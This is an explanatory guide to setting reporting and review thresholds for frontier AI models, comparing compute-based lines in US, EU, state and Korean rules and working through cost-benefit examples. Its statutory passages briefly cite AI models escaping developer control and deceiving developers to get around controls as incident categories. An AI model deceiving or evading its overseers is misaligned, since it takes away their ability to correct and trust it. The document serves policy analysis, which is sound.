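# How to Set Mandatory Reporting and Review Thresholds for Advanced AI Models by Risk Domain

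## What reporting and review thresholds are, and which ones exist

A reporting or review threshold is a measured value above which a legal duty applies to an AI model or to the company that develops it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may have to register with an agency, publish a safety plan, report accidents, allow audits, submit the model for government testing or wait for permission before release. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, South Korea and three American states have adopted such thresholds, and Congress is considering several more.

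The models in question are *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Unlike software built for one job, the same general-purpose model can draft a contract, write a program and explain a chemical reaction. Which models count as the most capable changes over time, so a statute needs a definition that a lawyer can check. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose text dates from 22 July, takes the usual approach. It defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 operations, where a foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses.

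That quantity is the model's *training compute*. An AI model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, computers feed data through the weights, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat. Each pass consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations. The figure 10^26 means a hundred trillion trillion operations. Under the FRONTIER text, training compute includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run.

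### Why governments draw a line

Most AI models do routine work such as filtering spam, recommending films or transcribing speech, but the frontier laws are aimed at much more serious dangers. The danger described in the FRONTIER bill is a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might have helped someone build a weapon, acted without supervision in ways that would be criminal in a person, or escaped its developer's control. If every maker of a spam filter had to report on such dangers, many small firms would pay for paperwork that was of no use to the government, and officials would struggle to find the few reports that mattered. The bill therefore directs the responsible official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk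 and exclude the rest. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the drafters of an earlier Senate bill set its 10^26 threshold high for the same reason, to cover frontier systems and exclude routine commercial ones.

A threshold also has to be usable early, before there is a model to test. Compute has a major practical advantage here because a company knows roughly how much it is about to buy and can tell a regulator before the training run begins. However, compute measures the effort that went into a model and only loosely indicates what the model can do.

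It helps to distinguish a *screen*, which picks out models for a closer look, from a *trigger*, which is a finding that has consequences. Airport security uses both. Every passenger walks through a metal detector, which is a quick screen. Most beeps come from belts and keys, so an officer searches the passenger to find the cause, and finding a knife is a trigger. For AI models, a compute threshold works as a screen, and a test result can be a trigger, for instance evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws without help. A law that imposes heavy consequences based on compute alone would burden developers of harmless models, while a law with triggers but no screen would require the government to examine every model closely.

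### The ladder of duties

In current laws and bills, the duties a developer takes on by crossing a threshold range from light to heavy. The July version of FRONTIER contains most of them.

Registration is the lightest requirement. In the version described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large frontier developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public list. The agency would learn little beyond who is building frontier models.

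The next kind of reporting is the published report, which takes two forms. A *framework* applies to the whole company and explains how it decides that a model is too dangerous, how it guards the weights, and who signs off on release. A *transparency report* covers one model and is published when that model is released. It describes the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around frameworks in particular, across American states and abroad.

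Both documents describe what a developer intends or believes. Incident reports are the first of these duties to provide evidence that something has gone wrong. The July text lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control over the model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

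The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor checks. Illinois requires audits that confirm a developer complies with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. FRONTIER would require a similar compliance audit of large developers. For the very largest, it would also require an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

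In government testing, officials or government evaluators run the model themselves. The furthest-reaching proposal is the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use.

Licensing is the strictest requirement because a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it. Under every lighter duty, the developer can release the model unless someone intervenes. All three of the main federal bills include an emergency power to halt a model. This power can also stop a release, but it is less strict than licensing because the government has to act first and justify its action.

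### How the present lines came about

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, set the first American threshold when President Biden issued it in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these by capability, as large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. Models that fit this description were covered even if they had safeguards.

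In practice, the order used a cruder test. It directed the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting, and until the department did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

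President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since used the same threshold. California adopted it in SB 53, signed in September 2025, New York in its RAISE Act, and Illinois in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the threshold as 10^26 in all three laws. The heavier duties apply only to larger companies, which in California means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Tech Jacks Solutions reported the same revenue threshold in the Illinois bill before it became law.

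*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 enactments. It treats the three frontier laws as an apparently deliberate set, in which California supplies transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois the audit. But California also requires incident reports, so the roles overlap. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a shared template, to which Illinois added the audit, stronger channels for whistleblowers inside companies and a bar on local AI rules. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which, according to the NYU Stern Center, industry had heavy influence.

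The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations used in training, a tenth of the American figure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold carries "systemic risk", and the model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also ties safety duties to training compute but leaves the number to a presidential decree.

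Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, sorts models by a classified test of cyber capability. An essay by two members of Congress, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a 30-day review that developers enter voluntarily. Critics dispute how voluntary it is in practice. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing because, it says, the president decides what standards new models must meet and when companies may release them. Hashim and colleagues likewise write that a licensing statute would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Five Democratic senators complained in August of opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic,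 Opaque Oversight* (2026). If the critics are right, the United States already has licensing in effect, the heaviest duty on the ladder, without a published threshold or an act of Congress.

Six companies also promised audits in September, when they signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

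### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, and its drafts have grown stricter. The Senate bill with the high threshold, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a federal testing programme, mainly so that Congress could base later rules on measurements. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, stayed close to the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it uses the same 10^26 threshold but adds a revenue test even for ordinary frontier developers.

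FRONTIER followed as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That version would have barred states from imposing new requirements on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and the Trahan summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law it covered. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in force, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, is not formally a sponsor of it.

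Two stricter proposals joined it within weeks. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. Targeted News Service dates Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act to 3 December. MONITOR would require a licence, while SAFE would require models to meet government safety standards and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Neither Jacobs's announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives a compute figure for either bill, so the table shows dashes for both.

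| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Measure | Line | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Revoked January 2025 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security and test results to the government |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | Training compute | More than 10^25 | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risk |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Training compute, plus revenue for heavier duties | More than 10^26 | Publish framework and model reports; report incidents |
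| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, since amended | Training compute, plus developer size | More than 10^26 | Publish framework; report incidents |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026 | Training compute, plus developer size | More than 10^26 | Publish framework; undergo yearly outside audit |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | In force since January 2026 | Training compute | Left to presidential decree | Assess and reduce risks |
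| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In effect, voluntary | Test of cyber capability | Classified | Submit model for review before release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Senate bill of 2025 | Training compute | More than 10^26 | Undergo federal testing |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 | Duties close to those of the states |
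| FRONTIER Act (US) | Introduced 23 July 2026; since revised | Training compute, plus revenue and spending | More than 10^26 (July text) | Publish reports; audits and outside verification for larger developers |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft, December 2026 | — | — | Pass government testing before deployment |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Announced 3 December 2026 | — | — | Obtain a licence before release |

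The repeated use of 10^26 is weaker evidence for that threshold than it looks. Illinois followed California and New York, and the June federal draft largely adopted the states' definitions. The 2023 order used the same number as a stopgap until the Commerce Department came up with something better.

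## Defining the harm and deciding how much risk justifies a duty

A legislature that copies a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute from an earlier law has not first decided what the threshold is for. A model can be very good at finding software flaws but of little use in a laboratory, so a threshold that suits one danger may miss the other. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised California to start from the outcome it wanted and let that guide the threshold.

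A rule that doesn't define the harm it is meant to prevent can be obeyed without achieving its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws that rely on a measurable stand-in for their real purpose, gives an example from the Cold War. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never legally "in orbit". The two sides did not agree on better wording until 1979. One of the article's remedies is to write the purpose into the rule, which a frontier AI law does by defining the harm.

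### What the laws count as harm

California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. The EU's "systemic risk" is much broader. The table draws on AGORA's archive copy of the California statute, *California SB 53* (2025), the FRONTIER Act bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, and the AI Act's definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

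| | SB 53 (California) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | "Significant impact" on the EU market; no figure |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that is not publicly available, with the same weapons or a cyber weapon | No separate clause |
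| Rights and society | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Fundamental rights, public health, safety, security and society as a whole |
| Fall in share prices | No express exclusion | Does not count as property damage | No express exclusion |

FRONTIER's definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, so the definition could still apply if a terrorist released the germ. But the bill attaches no probability to "foreseeable" or "material", and lawyers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death is material. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's RAISE bill set a stricter test. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, so a foreseeable 5% chance of disaster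 might not qualify.

The bill also sets limits of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in losses. If the two limits are meant to be equivalent, they put the same value, about $20 million, on a death and a serious injury. Both apply to a single incident, a term the bill does not define. If a model helped criminals commit 2,000 frauds of $1 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no fraud would reach the limit if each counted as a separate incident.

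Harm on that scale counts only if it comes about by one of the three routes (weapons help, unsupervised conduct or escape from control). This condition is easy to miss because some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, list the routes alongside the casualty figure as if any one item were enough. The unsupervised conduct has to be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If a hospital network let a model set drug doses and a single faulty update killed 60 patients, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition and be left to medical and product-liability law. Nobody would have built a weapon, the model would not have evaded anyone's control, and an honest mistake is not usually murder or assault.

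The main difference between the FRONTIER bill and California's SB 53 is that FRONTIER's weapons route includes the word "cyber". If a criminal uses a model to write malicious code and directs the attack personally, SB 53's weapons clause does not apply, and its cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. FRONTIER would cover the case if the model's help was not publicly available.

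Neither text specifies who is receiving the help. A model that is no use to an expert might help a novice a great deal, or the reverse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds the same gap in companies' thresholds and warns that tests that leave out expert attackers can underestimate the risk. A regulator writing rules under either law would have to specify the type of user as well as the weapon.

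The EU definition has a different weakness. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that qualifies this year could therefore stop qualifying once rivals overtake it, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The EU list is also harder to apply because of its breadth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that tests of what a model can do reveal little about risks to fundamental rights, so a regulator would need other evidence for that part of the definition.

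### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Both American texts exclude harm from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a chemistry textbook. The exclusion is based on *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. It describes marginal risk as generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give good statistics.

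How much risk a new model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% when attackers have only the internet and textbooks. Models that anyone can download have already raised it to 1.8%, and a new model would raise it to 2%. That is double the chance with only the internet and textbooks, but just 0.2 percentage points more than with the downloadable models, so the developer can truthfully describe the added risk as small.

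FRONTIER is unclear about whether help from another foundation model counts as publicly available. Its general exclusion does not let a developer cite another foundation model as the public source, but its weapons route covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", without that qualification. If a free model already gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available and that its own model therefore poses no catastrophic risk by that route. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan repeats the phrase without clarifying it. SB 53 avoids the problem because its test is whether the help is expert-level.

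*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a practical case for comparing new models with existing ones. It argues that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, and it proposes lighter checks for models well behind the frontier. OpenAI reasoned similarly before releasing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers compared them with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which were already free to download. They emphasized this comparison more than in earlier releases because a company can do little to intervene once people have the weights.

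The EU has adopted the idea only for model security. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

Small increases in risk can add up. If ten releases each raise the chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points, and a regulator allows any increase below 0.25, every release passes while the chance climbs from 1% to 3%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies this problem in comparisons with the latest models and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred,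 explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues observe that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths. A company also often cannot see what safeguards a rival has. And some risks grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to the harm even when it is no more capable than the first.

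A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for unacceptable risk-taking. It argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be roughly three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputes that ratio with an example that makes the concept look even worse. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of about 3 percentage points even though a catastrophe is almost certain.

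A statute can use both baselines if it uses them for different purposes. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the technology of 2023, shows how much danger AI has added in total. A comparison with today's downloadable models shows how much good it would do to restrain one more developer, so it should factor into the decision about whether the duty is worth imposing.

### When a duty is worth its cost

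The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. To decide on a duty, a government needs two more quantities: the share of the harm that the duty would prevent, and what the duty costs. A duty is worth imposing when

probability of harm × size of harm × share averted > cost of the duty.

A duty pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost, which includes staff time, fees and any loss from a delayed release. Dividing that cost by the size of the harm, and then by the share of the harm the duty would avert, gives the break-even probability. The duty pays for itself if the probability of the harm is higher than that.

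All the figures in this example are invented. A possible catastrophe would cost $10 billion, equal to 500 casualties at the bill's implied rate. A short report costs $100,000 per model and averts 1% of the expected harm, mostly by alerting officials early. A full review costs $30 million and averts 30%.

| | Report | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | $100,000 | $30 million |
| Share of harm averted | 1% | 30% |
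| Break-even probability | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected saving at a 0.3% risk | $300,000 | $9 million |
| Expected saving at a 2% risk | $2 million | $60 million |

For a model with a 0.3% chance of causing the catastrophe, the report is worth three times its cost, while the review would cost $30 million to save $9 million. At 2%, both are worthwhile. The review prevents 30 times as much harm as the report but costs 300 times as much, so its risk threshold should be ten times higher. A law that sets the same threshold for both will require either reviews of too many models or reports on too few.

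The baseline affects the share of harm that a review averts. If a free model already offers attackers most of the same help, reviewing the new one might avert 3% of the harm instead of 30%, which would raise the review's break-even probability from 1% to 10%. The duty to review would then be a poor way to reduce the danger, even though the danger is unchanged.

Reports are also worth more than the simple calculation suggests if they help officials choose which models to review. The share averted should include that benefit.

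Better numbers would help regulators decide how much risk justifies a duty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a risk into scenarios and estimates how often someone starts each one, how likely the remaining steps are, and how much harm would follow. It argues for using figures because they can be shown to be wrong. If a model of cyber risk predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly totals do not change, reviewers know they must correct the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. The EU's code accepts either numerical estimates or labels such as "moderate", which cannot be used in calculations.

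### Misses and false alarms

A regulator cannot observe a model's true probability of causing harm, so it sets a threshold on a proxy, such as compute or a test score. Any such threshold produces both *misses*, which are dangerous models that fall below it, and *false alarms*, which are harmless models that land above it. Some errors are acceptable for the sake of a simple rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* illustrates this with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely", even though some drivers are safe at 60 and others are dangerous at 50.

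Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous and the other 95 are harmless. Each dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing the $10 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. A low threshold covers 40 models, including all 5 dangerous ones, while a high threshold covers 8, including 3 dangerous ones. The two duties have the same costs and effects as before.

| | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
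| Models above the line | 40 | 8 |
| Dangerous models caught | 5 | 3 |
| Misses | 0 | 2 |
| False alarms | 35 | 5 |
| Net saving if the duty is a report | $46 million | $29.2 million |
| Net saving if the duty is a review | $300 million | $660 million |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 2 more dangerous models but also covers 30 more harmless ones. The 32 extra reports cost $3.2 million and prevent an expected $20 million of harm, so reporting should use the low threshold. The 32 extra reviews cost $960 million and prevent an expected $600 million of harm, so review should use the high threshold.

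That second conclusion reverses if the catastrophe would cost more than $16 billion. At $20 billion instead of $10 billion, for example, the extra reviews prevent $1.2 billion of harm, and the low line becomes the better choice for both duties. Nobody can estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe closely enough to say with confidence whether it is above or below $16 billion. A government could still improve the result by making the line more accurate. If a better test removed most of the 35 false alarms without missing a dangerous model, the low line would be the better choice for reviews even at $10 billion.

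### When nobody can estimate the probability

The probability of harm is the hardest figure to estimate for frontier models. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes uncertainty about both what the effects will be and how likely they are. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree on the probability of severe harms.

The precautionary approach is to act before the evidence is complete, and the EU's code invokes it for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Under the code, companies should consider current trends in development and adoption when they identify risks, and add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that users find a way around. These allowances are sensible because each of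 these problems tends to make a model look safer than it is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own. A delayed model might have helped to find a drug or detect a wildfire, and California's legislature lists advances in medicine and wildfire prevention among the benefits it expects from AI. The principle also doesn't specify how large a safety margin should be. The EU's code partly concedes this criticism by requiring scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, but applying that rule still requires an estimate of the risk.

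It is more useful to look for duties that remain justified across the whole range of disagreement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes *robust decision making*, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures, but cautions that it is largely untried on frontier AI. The earlier figures can be used for a small version of this test, in which three experts put the chance of the $10 billion catastrophe at 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%.

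| Estimated probability | Net saving from a report | Net saving from a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | –$50,000 | –$28.5 million |
| 0.5% | $400,000 | –$15 million |
| 5% | $4.9 million | $120 million |

If the least worried expert is right, the report wastes $50,000. That is a small price for protection in case either of the others is right, so a government can require reports without settling the argument. The decision about reviews carries a large risk either way. Requiring one for every frontier model would mean siding with the third expert, and never requiring one would mean siding with the other two. It makes more sense to use a trigger, which requires a review only after a report or test provides some evidence about the particular model.

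### The benefits-outweigh-risk standard

Under FRONTIER, a model's catastrophic risk would be acceptable if independent verification organizations found that the model's benefits outweighed it. The July text directs them to consider the probability and magnitude of both. The test has some merit, because a rule that demanded zero risk would ban every capable model, and the bill at least makes assessors consider what society would lose without the model.

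However, the standard should compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, not a model's total benefits with its total risks. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, fifty times its cost, but the standard would not require it because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk the standard permits. Regulations could close this gap, since the bill lets the Under Secretary set the minimum requirements for assessments.

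The bill also limits what counts as a risk, excluding publicly accessible information and falls in share value, but sets no matching limits on benefits. An assessor could credit a model with all the useful work it does, even if a rival's model would do that work just as well, and the definition doesn't rule out counting the developer's own profits. Comparing total benefits with marginal risk favours approval. A single total also hides whether the people who benefit are the same people who are in danger.

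The costs and benefits may also be too uncertain to calculate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical fields with high uncertainty, and notes that it works badly for harms that are hard to measure. Two honest assessors could differ a hundredfold on the probability of a catastrophe and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

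The bill's emergency power lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary does not have to weigh the model's benefits, so a model could satisfy its assessor and still be suspended. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, this definition, read literally, could cover any model that carries such a chance today, even if the disaster might be years away. If Congress means the power for emergencies, the definition should require the harm itself to be imminent.

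The EU's code offers an alternative to the balancing test. Companies define measurable tiers of risk in advance, mostly by capability, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable once a safety margin is included. Large benefits do not raise the limit, although companies choose the tiers themselves. FRONTIER could combine the two approaches by requiring every safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs, then capping the remaining risk regardless of how useful the model is.

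## Choosing what to measure: training compute, capability tests and reach

Most proposals estimate risk indirectly, using training compute, scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or number of users. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, based on how well a model predicts text.

Of the three measures, training compute is available earliest. Developers need an at least partly trained model to run capability tests, and they can count users only after release. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield argues for starting with compute mainly because of this timing. Belfield concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover them only after training or even releasing a model. By then, someone may have stolen the weights.

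### How to count training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

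A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was about this size. Its training compute falls between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American states' threshold of 10^26.

Many recent models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which pass each token through only a few of their many specialised groups of parameters. The formula should therefore include only the parameters that are active for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24, a tenth of the first model's, although it has two and a half times as many parameters. An official who used the full trillion would get 9 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's line.

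Hardware use provides a separate check on a developer's reported training compute. If a developer runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of capacity for 60 days, the chips perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. But it also finds that the EU, American and British approaches all rely on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

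After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers fine-tune it on selected examples and use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the compute for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The formula can miss much of the compute in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, so developers need to add the compute used to generate them separately. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also count fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

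Counting later training makes it harder to tell who has built a frontier model. The House bill adds any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" to the compute of the original run. If a start-up spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a downloadable model that already exceeded 10^26, the result would also exceed it. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and it is unclear whether a few hours of fine-tuning would qualify. The start-up would escape the heavier duties, which also depend on revenue and spending, but the definition should still specify whether fine-tuning alone makes a company a frontier developer.

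### How many models cross each line

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so counts depend on outside estimates. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Only a few, such as xAI's Grok 3, appeared to have passed 10^26. These totals can only have grown since, but they are little help in judging whether the most capable models of 2026 exceed the American threshold of 10^26.

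A disclosure in December suggests that many are not. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less. These models included some that advanced the frontier of capability, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

McCandlish was describing single training runs. A statutory total that added later modifications to an earlier model could be higher, so some of these models might still qualify. If any of its models had passed 10^26, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under the FRONTIER definition and would still have company-wide duties, such as publishing a safety framework. But duties that apply to each frontier model separately, such as publishing a transparency report, would not cover a model below the threshold,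 however capable.

### The European presumption of systemic risk

A provider can rebut the AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can submit its arguments with the notification. The arguments must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk. High compute alone does not defeat such an argument, so a provider could point to evidence that an inefficient training run produced a model well behind the frontier. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

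The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as carrying systemic risk, using criteria listed in the Act that include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The provider of a model above the threshold must therefore show that it is an exception, while the Commission must make the case for including a model below it.

The American definitions have no equivalent, so evidence about a model's abilities cannot change whether it meets the 10^26 threshold. A company can apply that rule without asking anyone, but because some models are trained more efficiently than others, the law can cover a weak model and miss a strong one.

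### Why compute drifts away from capability

Belfield assumed that AI would keep improving largely through bigger training runs, and acknowledged that the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have improved significantly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined results from many tests into one scale, compared them with training compute, and found that each year developers need about six times less compute to reach the same capability.

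Some estimates are much higher. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the annual improvement at about 60-fold. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that initially required 10^26 operations.

| Time since the first model | Compute needed at 6 times less per year | Compute needed at 60 times less per year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
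| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the slower rate, the capability falls below the EU's line after about 15 months. At the faster rate, this takes about seven.

A reply to the LessWrong post argues that the higher figure depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The reply accepts that this catching up is real but distinguishes it from improvement in the best available methods. A regulator has reason to care about both, because the best methods determine how much compute the next frontier model needs, and catching up determines how soon a smaller company can match a model that the law already covers.

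Ansari cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, which brings a growing number of ordinary models above any fixed threshold. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, according to Ansari. This change looks risky after McCandlish's disclosure, because it could exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026. It seemed modest when the largest training runs were the best guide to the strongest models.

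A count of training operations also captures some sources of capability poorly. In *distillation*, for example, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model benefits from the computation that produced the stronger one, but its own training total may be small.

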